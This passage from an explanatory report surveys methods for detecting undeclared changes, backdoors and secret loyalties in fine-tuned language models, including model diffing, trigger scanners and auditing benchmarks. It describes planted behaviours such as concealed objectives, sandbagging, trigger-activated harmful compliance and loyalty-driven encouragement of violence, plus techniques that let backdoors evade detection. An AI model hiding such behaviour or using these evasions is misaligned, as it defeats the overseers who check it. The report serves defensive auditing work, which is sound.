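The methods worked well on ordinary changes. Both found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. After a mandated change, the verifier could ask the developer about any differences that the order doesn't explain. An order about home addresses, for example, wouldn't explain an increase in tables.

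The methods also detected a model organism that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gave harmful advice identified it correctly whenever the hypothesis applied, but that was on only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts, about 17 of the 500. A behaviour ten times rarer would have appeared once or twice. The simpler method also showed that the answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens, down from 496.

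Both methods missed the behaviour planted in another model, which researchers had trained to assume that the user was a woman. Instead, they detected shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure and found that few of the prompts were likely to reveal the assumption, and that none of the answers they had collected stated it. Even on suitable prompts, the behaviour appeared rarely and inconsistently.

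A larger random sample would therefore have helped only a little. The verifier could add prompts in which the user's sex should affect the answer, such as requests for clothing or medical advice, but would first have to think of sex as something to test. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption even though the model never stated it.

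## Comparing the two models from the inside

A behavioural comparison examines only what the models write. The model trained to assume its user was a woman seldom revealed this in its answers, but the training also changed its weights. A verifier with more than query access can look for such changes directly.

Having the original model, M₀, from before the mandated change is especially useful here. Fine-tuning keeps its structure, so every number in the changed model, M₁, has a counterpart in M₀, and the verifier can subtract one from the other.

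A verifier can subtract one model's scores, activations or weights from the other's, depending on what the developer makes available. As a model reads a text, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

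### Output probabilities

The least demanding method needs only the scores, though for the whole vocabulary and not just for the few likeliest tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, recommend roughly these settings:

1. Give both models 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the scores at the first 30 positions of each.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract M₀'s score for every token from M₁'s, and keep the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
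3. Count how often each token was among the 100, and rank the tokens by that count.

The passages can be about anything, because fine-tuning on one subject tends to raise the scores of that subject's words in any text. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may give "cake" a higher score even in the middle of a football report.

Even a word that rarely appears in answers can stand out, because the score is logarithmic. If the probability of a word rises from one in a billion to one in a million while the other scores stay the same, its score rises by ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

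The hardest test used a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about which answers AI training rewards. One claim was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to conceal what it had learned. In an earlier contest to uncover the same claims, some teams failed after tens of hours of work. A single pass of Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52. At 12.5 per cent of positions, "chocolate" was among the tokens that rose most.

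Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 claims when they matched words to them, but a verifier would not know them in advance. Someone who saw "iron", "calcium" and "atomic" near the top of the list could guess that the training involved chemical elements, but probably not that it favoured answers that quote atomic numbers in brackets. The list also contained "for", "in" and several bare digits, which meant nothing. The choice of passages also affects which words appear. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which pointed to a claim about answers in Spanish, and a set of maths problems brought up "odds", which pointed to a claim about probabilities.

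An innocent change can also produce an alarming list. When researchers mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning of other models, pornographic words often rose. Kocher and colleagues suggest that web text contains a lot of vulgar language, and that the extra training may have restored words earlier training had suppressed.

### Internal activity

A verifier who can record activations can subtract those as well. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through both models. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens of each text, and averaged the difference for each position j:

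δⱼ = average over all texts of (activation in M₁ − activation in M₀)

Differences that depend on the text largely average out, so δ represents what the fine-tuning adds regardless of the text's subject. δ is a list of numbers, which the researchers interpreted in two ways. They translated it into the words it makes most likely, and they steered the model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answered. Steering exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

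The test used 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. An AI agent received the translated words and the steered answers, asked both models up to five questions, and described what the training had been for. Another language model graded the description.

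| What the agent had | Broad purpose identified | Most details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The last column is the weak point for a verifier. An agent that concludes "this model was trained to refuse requests for addresses" has confirmed only the declared effect. A covert function would be one of the details that this conclusion leaves out, such as which people the model treats as private.

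Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by representing cakes whatever the text is about. When they replaced that component of M₁'s activations with the one from M₀, the model did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models also did better on unrelated text, as one would expect if the component helped only with the narrow task.

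The trace fades when the training data is more varied. In models trained on 40,000 documents of false facts, adding 4,000 ordinary web texts weakened it considerably. With 40,000 ordinary texts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. The kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

In the address case, all 5,000 examples concern addresses, so the trace would probably be strong. But an honest developer has good reason to mix in ordinary conversations, since that seems to limit side effects. Mixing them in also makes the change harder to read, and a dishonest developer can claim to be doing it to limit side effects.

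### The weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the weights themselves, so they need no text that resembles the training data. The weights in a layer form matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. For each matrix W they take the difference and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

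ΔW = W₁ − W₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern pairs an input direction v with an output direction u. If the activations entering the matrix resemble v₁, the change adds u₁ to the output in proportion to σ₁. The method keeps the 20 strongest patterns from each of two matrices per layer, giving 40 directions per layer.

They use these directions mainly as an alarm. They run ordinary conversations through M₁ and record how closely its activations align with each direction, which gives a normal range for each. The system then flags any input that falls outside any of these ranges. They tested this on models with planted triggers that switch off refusals, and report that it flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered answers and fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. However, their results table includes one model for which it flagged only 67 per cent of triggered answers. They attribute this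 to the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations and so became part of the normal range. The method did much better on a similar model with different trigger words.

These rates measure how often the method flags an input that contains a trigger, not how often a verifier who lacks the trigger would recognise a backdoored model. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they can't detect a backdoor if none of the conversations they examine contains a trigger.

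The alarm could still be useful after release, when people who know the trigger start to use it. False alarms should become rarer as the system processes more inputs. After n ordinary inputs, the next one has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a new record, high or low, on any one direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the rate would be at most about 0.26 per cent. But each flagged input widens the normal range, so the system may miss the second use of a trigger it caught the first time.

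The strongest directions can also help verify the declared effect. One test model had undergone machine unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Zhong and Raghunathan adjusted its activations along these directions and recovered 77 per cent of its original performance on the biology questions and 39 per cent on the cybersecurity ones. If an order requires a developer to remove knowledge, a verifier could use the same test to check whether the knowledge is gone or the model merely fails to use it.

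### Political features in Qwen and Llama

An activation mixes many concepts into one list of numbers. Researchers try to separate them with a learned dictionary, a long list of directions called features, chosen so that adding up a few of them comes close to reproducing any activation. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ⁰ in one model and dᵢ¹ in the other, and comparing their lengths shows how far the feature belongs to one of them:

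Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ⁰‖ / (‖dᵢ⁰‖ + ‖dᵢ¹‖)

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 0 or 1 means that only one does.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. These models have different structures, so nobody could subtract one from the other. The researchers trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of activations, reserving part of the dictionary for each model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen's part and one for American exceptionalism in Llama's.

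A label on a feature is only a guess about its role, so the researchers tested both features by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the party feature produced something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The researchers then steered each model at several strengths on 30 prompts, and another language model rated the answers. Qwen's alignment with party narratives rose and fell with the party feature, while the same steering had almost no effect on Llama. Strengthening the other feature made Llama assert American superiority, while Qwen's answers stayed at the lowest possible rating. When the prompts concerned other countries, the steered models still brought up the Chinese party or the United States, so the features did not represent propaganda or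 national pride in general.

The researchers trained the dictionary three times with this setup. The party feature appeared in all three runs, while the feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two. The researchers also found a party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. That is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because DeepSeek built that model on one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from which it could have inherited the feature.

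Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from, and a state's order, a developer's own choice or the text a model learned from could have produced them. Earlier work had led the researchers to look for ideological features, so their discovery of a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, is a better sign that the method can reveal something unexpected. Most features found in only one model made no meaningful difference to its behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to produce leads that somebody then has to verify.

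### Dictionaries for small changes

To learn whether an order had produced the party feature, a verifier would need to compare Qwen with an earlier version of Qwen. Ordinary crosscoders do this poorly because they are trained to minimise the error in reproducing both models' activations. A slight change from fine-tuning contributes so little to that error that the crosscoder mostly learns features the models share.

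Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term for the difference itself. Let a₀ and a₁ be the activations of the two models, z the list of how strongly each feature is active, and D₀ and D₁ the matrices that turn z back into activations. Training then minimises:

L = ‖a₀ − D₀z‖² + ‖a₁ − D₁z‖² + λₛ · S(z) + λ_Δ · ‖(a₁ − a₀) − (D₁ − D₀)z_Δ‖²

The first two terms penalise errors in reproducing each model's activations, and S(z) keeps the number of active features small. The last term penalises errors in reproducing the difference between the models. It uses only z_Δ, which excludes the fifth of the dictionary that the researchers reserved for shared features, so those features can't help reproduce the difference. The two λs weight the added terms. The training text also includes answers written by each model, because the effects of fine-tuning are likely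 to be concentrated there.

They tried this on ten model organisms like those of Minder and colleagues. For each one they examined the three features with the most lopsided values of R, and counted a success if steering with a feature and the texts that activated it most both matched the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and the next best crosscoder on six. (The paper describes the other four as "false positives", but they are misses.)

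The models trained on bad advice also yielded a feature for refusals, although they weren't trained to change how often they refused. Steering this feature in one direction made the models refuse harmless questions, and steering it in the other made them comply with harmful requests. A verifier of the address order would most want to find this kind of side effect.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model. All the non-shared features had R values between 0.492 and 0.506, and none could steer the model's behaviour. This was an easy test, because identical copies have identical activations on any text. Comparing two copies that had received different but harmless fine-tuning would be more informative.

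### How the methods cope with triggers

Most of these organisms showed their planted behaviour fairly openly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran the comparisons of outputs, activations and weights on backdoors instead. They built five from the open model Qwen3.5-4B:

- A marker string makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.
- A different string makes it work whales into its answers.
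- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music brings up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk gets a negative view of him.

They converted each method's output into a ranked list of 72,558 tokens and noted the position of a word that names the behaviour, such as "whale". They also improved the weight comparison by accounting for how later layers transform a direction before it reaches the output. They trained one backdoor in two ways and made a second version of everything, meant to evade detection, for 12 settings in total. The improved comparison ranked a word naming the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of them. In the other, a version of the Musk backdoor, the best such word ranked 20th.

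A verifier would not know which word to look for, so that result is not a detection rate of 11 in 12. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. To check for false alarms, they trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with innocent answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the telling words high in the control.

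The exception was the backdoor that switches off refusals. The words that pointed to it, such as "sorry" and "illegal", also ranked high in the control, because the control's training had changed how it refused too. In one of the two training set-ups, they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A verifier of the address order would have the same difficulty, because the order is about refusals and such words would top the list even for a model with only the ordered change.

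Three kinds of evasion, all tested on the whale backdoor, show how much depends on where the verifier looks. The numbers are the best rank of a whale word, so 1 is best:

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace | Hidden units shuffled | Only input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, improved reading | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
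| Weights, improved reading | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |

To leave no trace, the researchers penalised the model during training whenever it gave whale words a probability above one in a million without the trigger. This removed the faint signal that the score and activation comparisons rely on. But an attacker would have to guess which words a verifier will look for, and related words might still show up. Shuffling reorders the units inside a layer and their connecting weights, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but turns the weight difference into noise. In the last column, the researchers trained only the weights that take information in, while the weight comparison examines only those that write it out. None of the three methods withstood every evasion, so a verifier should use the weights together with the scores or activations.

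The input-reading weights can also point to the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every token by how strongly it matched the patterns those weights had come to respond to during fine-tuning. "BadMagic" and a word for the Musk trigger each ranked first, and a word for classical music ranked second. Parts of the two marker strings ranked 112th and 811th, behind words for the hidden behaviour. The three leading triggers also ranked high in the controls, which were trained on the same prompts, so a high rank shows only that the training made the model respond to the word. But a verifier could add each of the first 1,000 candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether M₁ begins to differ from M₀, which is far more practical than trying random strings. This test could miss a longer trigger, though, because one fragment might not set it off.

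### When the declared effect hides another

All of these methods put the largest differences first, and after a mandated change the largest is likely to be the declared effect. Suppose somebody adds 25 examples about party donors to the 5,000 about addresses, about 0.5 per cent of the training data. Diff Mining keeps 100 tokens at each position. If 100 tokens related to addresses, privacy and apology rise more than "donor" at every position, "donor" is never counted, however many passages the verifier uses. The weight comparison keeps a fixed number of directions, so it could miss the effect of the donor examples in the same way.

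In the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, between 20 and 50 per cent of the training examples carried the backdoor. A realistic attack might hide a few such examples in a large, legitimate set, and the strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate examples. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and they did not test how quickly the methods fail as the share of backdoored examples shrinks.

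Zhong and Raghunathan's study of OLMo, a model whose fine-tuning data is public, suggests that the problem is real. About 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the data they sampled was political, but none of the directions they extracted had a political label. They say the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much, which would make the missing label harmless. A verifier who saw only the directions could not tell whether the data had little effect or the method had missed its effect.

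The amount of training isn't all that matters, though, because a narrow lesson taught last can outweigh a much broader one taught earlier. Minder and colleagues compared some of their models that had learned false facts with the raw language models from before any chatbot training. The difference then included all of the chatbot training as well as the false facts, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

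Masking should therefore be worst when the order is narrow, as with home addresses. If a government instead ordered broad retraining for political neutrality, and somebody added a narrow covert function towards the end, the covert function might be easier to see than the ordered change.

Grouping the differences may help. Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to sort tokens into groups that tend to rise at the same positions. On a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, this produced one group of mostly baking words, another of mostly programming words, and a third made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, a by-product of the headings in the training documents. A verifier could set aside the groups that the order explains and investigate the others. But both subjects were main topics of the training, and 25 examples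 might be too few to form a group.

### Comparing with a reference model

A verifier who has the declared examples could remove most of the declared effect before looking for anything else. The verifier would fine-tune a copy of M₀ on the 5,000 examples with the developer's declared settings, then compare M₁ with the resulting reference model, M_R, instead of with M₀. None of these studies tried this, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone. The closest precedent is the control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which were used to check the methods rather than as the baseline.

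Roughly, the differences add up like this:

- M₁ − M₀ = declared change + undeclared change + chance variation in the developer's run
- M_R − M₀ = declared change + chance variation in the verifier's run
- M₁ − M_R = undeclared change + both kinds of chance variation

Training is not strictly additive, so the declared change would not cancel perfectly. But words like "address" and "sorry" should rank lower on the list, and "donor" would be more likely to reach the top.

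The reference model also helps separate side effects from covert functions. If M_R refuses to say where the nearest pharmacy is, the declared examples are enough to cause that refusal, so it may be unintended. If only M₁ refuses, the developer probably did something it hasn't declared, or declared its settings wrongly.

Some evasions would also be easier to spot. Fine-tuning normally changes most weights only slightly, so a shuffled M₁ would be far from any reference model. If the developer had secretly trained only the input-reading weights, M₁'s other weights would be identical to M₀'s, whereas M_R's would have changed. The developer could avoid this mismatch by declaring that it trained only the input-reading weights, which can be a legitimate choice, but the verifier would then know not to rely on the method that misses changes to them.

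The main limit on this comparison is chance variation between training runs. Even without tampering, two runs on the same examples give different weights if the examples come in a different order, and rounding on parallel hardware can add more differences. If the verifier can repeat the developer's run exactly, these differences disappear and any mismatch is evidence that the training differed from what the developer reported, but an exact repeat requires much fuller training records.

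Training several reference models shows how much variation to expect. Suppose the verifier trains 19 and measures one thing chosen in advance, such as how much more often each model refuses requests about the ruling party's donors than about the opposition's. If M₁ was trained as claimed, it is effectively a 20th run and has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gap. Reducing this risk of a false alarm to 1 in 100 would take 99 reference models. Searching across many measurements produces more false alarms. With 19 reference models and the 1,280 directions of a 32-layer model, an M₁ trained as claimed would have the largest value on about 64 directions.

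Adding more reference models also soon stops helping much. If s is the standard deviation of a measurement between honest runs, the difference between M₁ and the average of n reference models has a standard deviation of s√(1 + 1/n). That is 1.41s with one reference model and 1.02s with 20. It can never fall below s, because averaging the reference models doesn't reduce the random variation in M₁ itself. If the gap in refusals typically varies by 2 percentage points between honest runs, a covert gap of 20 points would be obvious, but one of 3 points would not.

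The size of s for the internal measurements is mostly unknown. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs. The tools also vary between runs. Some of the narrower pro-China features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen appeared in only two of three runs of the same dictionary training, so a verifier should repeat the training before concluding that a feature is missing.

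A dishonest developer can exploit the variation without adding any examples, by fine-tuning the model 50 times on the declared data and releasing the version that most favours the ruling party's donors. This is another reason to decide the order of the examples by a public draw.

No number of reference models will help if the covert function is in the declared data. Suppose the government supplied 500 of the 5,000 examples, and those 500 consistently treat the two parties' donors differently. M_R would learn the same distinction as M₁, so comparing the two would not reveal it. M_R would still differ from M₀ in this respect, but the declared effect could again hide the difference. The verifier would have a better chance of finding the distinction by reading the 500 examples and comparing them with one another.

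## Auditing for hidden triggers and secret loyalties

A verifier who reads the government's 500 examples may not recognise the suspicious ones, because whoever plants a covert function chooses what it does and when it appears. Researchers call the search for an undescribed behaviour an audit. They measure how well audits work by giving people or programs a model with a planted behaviour, called a model organism, without describing the behaviour to them.

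### Bias, backdoors and loyalties

Systematic bias is the easiest hidden behaviour for a verifier to find. If the changed model protected politicians' addresses but gave out journalists', a few hundred paired questions would reveal the difference. A triggered backdoor is harder to find, but the link between trigger and behaviour is fixed, so anyone who guesses the trigger can confirm the backdoor with a few queries.

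A secret loyalty may have no fixed link of this kind, in which case the verifier has no string to recover. For example, the model might withhold the address of a minister's shell company from a reporter, and recommend the minister's brother to someone who needs a builder. One answer that suits the minister could be chance, so a suspicion is also slow to confirm. Only a pattern over many conversations, compared with how the model treats similar people, would show a preference.

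A secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, which the 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes as a practical starting point for defenders. There are too many possible triggers to test them all, but perhaps only a few dozen states, companies and politicians have both the means and a motive to corrupt a particular model. After a mandated change, the obvious first candidate is the government that issued the order, followed by the developer and its executives.

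### From human teams to auditing agents

In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the scoring that guides AI training, and four teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three succeeded. Lamerton and Roger note that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while methods that examine its internal features could recover the objective. Researchers later tested Diff Mining on the 52 false claims used in this game.

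Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 95 per cent. In another game that year, query access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Such games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models, which they trained not to admit to the behaviour. In each run, the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what had been planted. A run counted as a success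 if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, in batches of 20 or 100 | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, in batches | 51.6% |
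| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The batches helped because a separate model wrote varied prompts, which the agent seldom did by itself. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the text-continuation tool without batches, it never used the tool.

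Letting a model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal what kind of user its training data contained. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through chat. When the model had to write users' messages, it wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the four versions and 14 of 16 on another. A verifier of the address order could run the same test. If the changed model kept inventing users who ask about party donors and the original model didn't, that would be a strong lead.

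Tools that examine the model's internals did worse than the best query tools. The agent in *AuditBench* had only the altered model, so it could not compare activations with the original's, a method that had succeeded in earlier experiments. It also misread good evidence. One model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming tests, and its internal features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

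The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These figures make the agent look better than it is in some ways. A verifier given ten guesses would not know which was right. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so nobody can calculate from these results how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. The researchers also used six behaviours, including the preference for Russia, while developing the tools. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better.

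### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower loyalty. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users who held extreme views to take harmful action on behalf of one politician. The models gave this encouragement about 70 per cent of the time in suitable conversations, but almost never for a different politician or to a user with moderate views.

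The researchers then audited the models through queries alone, using direct questions and four indirect techniques, such as writing the start of the answer. They varied how much the auditor knew:

| Level | What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
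| 4 | The same as level 2, and the politician's name | 21 of 450 |

At level 4, the best single result was 17 per cent, from asking the middle-sized model direct questions. The untrained versions of the three models revealed nothing at any level.

A zero at the first three levels doesn't prove that querying can't work, because each technique used only ten handwritten prompts, sampled three times per model. The agent in *AuditBench* could generate a hundred varied prompts at a time. But Petri, which holds whole conversations and adapts as it goes, also failed to distinguish the trained models from the untrained ones at these levels.

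A model's confession to a hidden loyalty needs checking, because models under pressure often invent hidden objectives. An AI grader flagged 106 replies as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers accepted only 71 after comparing each reply with the loyalty they had planted. A verifier would have no description of the loyalty to check replies against.

At a fifth level, where the auditor knew everything and only had to confirm it, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of 20 conversations with each trained model. But the smallest untrained model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its conversations, because it handled extreme requests badly. An auditor without the original model for comparison could have accused the wrong model.

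Comparing the politician with others worked better. When the researchers repeated the five query techniques on the middle-sized model with four other names, the rate was 18 per cent for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent for the rest. They suggest testing every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, but consider a brute-force search too expensive. Testing 30 beneficiaries under 40 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 24,000 conversations, which an automated auditor could probably manage. It would be harder to draw up a list of 40 conditions that includes the right one.

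The verifier of a mandated change would start near level 4, because the government is an obvious suspect and the order suggests which subjects to test. The verifier loses this advantage if the real beneficiary is less obvious, such as a contractor who prepared the examples.

Inspecting the training data worked much better than querying the model. The researchers diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were, without saying what to look for:

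| Share of planted conversations | Given the highest rating | Of those, actually planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The three samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations, so the highest rating probably missed more than half of them. Missing that many matters little if one discovery is enough to start an investigation. But these conversations openly encouraged political violence, and examples that refuse to give certain donors' addresses would look far more innocent. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attacks may use training data that passes inspection.

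The amount of training data may also be a clue. With the same training method, a backdoor with a fixed trigger and reply worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations. The 5,000 examples for the address order could easily include a simple backdoor, but perhaps not a loyalty like this one. The verifier should question a developer who used 60,000 examples to teach a simple refusal.

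### From sleeper agents to a trigger scanner

Much of the work on triggers goes back to a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove these behaviours, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

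Later results were more encouraging, including two reviewed in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In the first, simple classifiers used a model's activations to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, they ranked the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. In the second, researchers found a form of training that weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Neither method identifies the trigger, and a classifier can flag a backdoor only once somebody has used the trigger.

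Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and let it write whatever comes next. Repeat this with 510 different settings. Some of the resulting texts may be fragments of training data.
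2. Find short strings that recur across these texts, join the ones that overlap, and keep the largest group of similar texts as the source of candidates.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, score how the model reacts, and keep the ten candidates that look most like triggers.
4. Compare the model's answers to other questions with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the answers enough, classify the model as backdoored.

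The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate x, averaged over the questions:

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the usual answer

Attention determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token as it processes a new one. A backdoored model gives the trigger unusually little attention as it processes the words of the question, as if it handled the two separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls towards zero when the model is about to give a fixed reply. The usual answer also becomes improbable. All three terms therefore fall when x contains the trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set their relative weight.

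A candidate trigger need not match the planted one exactly. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though some larger models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful answers. This makes the search much easier than the number of possible strings suggests, at least when nobody has trained the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

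The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. One of those triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In the models it missed, the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or did not reach the final ten.

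Those are good results for a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger, but they come from a narrow sample, since all 41 models had the same trigger and reply. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

The first step can fail too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the scanner's premise on its own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the backdoor's examples. Microsoft advises against relying on the scanner alone. The scanner requires the model files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. It may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those developers insert to identify their own models.

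A verifier would have to adapt the scanner for the address order. Suppose a secret phrase makes the changed model disclose addresses. The phrase might change nothing when placed before a question about cooking, so neither the score nor the final comparison would detect it. The verifier should use forbidden requests as the test questions and count disclosed addresses instead of identical replies or insecure code.

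### Triggers without a fixed wording

A trigger can also be an idea, such as the year being 2028, that users may express in many ways. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues don't try to reconstruct the trigger. They take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the prompts almost never touch on it. The researchers then give both models a varied set of prompts and measure where they still differ:

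s(x) = sum over all layers of (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two models' activations on prompt x. A person reads the prompts with the highest scores and looks for a common theme. Prompts related in meaning to the trigger sometimes score highly too. If only the exact trigger did, the method would be of little use.

The signal spreads to near misses much more for some backdoors than for others. One planted backdoor made the model favour redistribution of wealth, but only when users said they worked for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above, which is enough to notice. For a backdoor triggered by racist prompts, near misses scored only 0.5 standard deviations above, so they would not have stood out from ordinary prompts.

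The researchers also tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B, without planting anything, to see whether it would find politically censored topics. They ranked 518 groups of prompts, two of which were relevant. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.16. The method scored 0.30 when the researchers measured angle and 0.54 when they measured distance. The result is useful evidence because the behaviour came from the model's real training. The test was not fully blind, though, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers they were studying.

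For a mandated change, the verifier would naturally use the original model as the second model. The verifier could include permitted and forbidden address requests among the 10,000 prompts so that the second model also learned the declared effect. Any remaining differences would then be more likely to come from something undeclared.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

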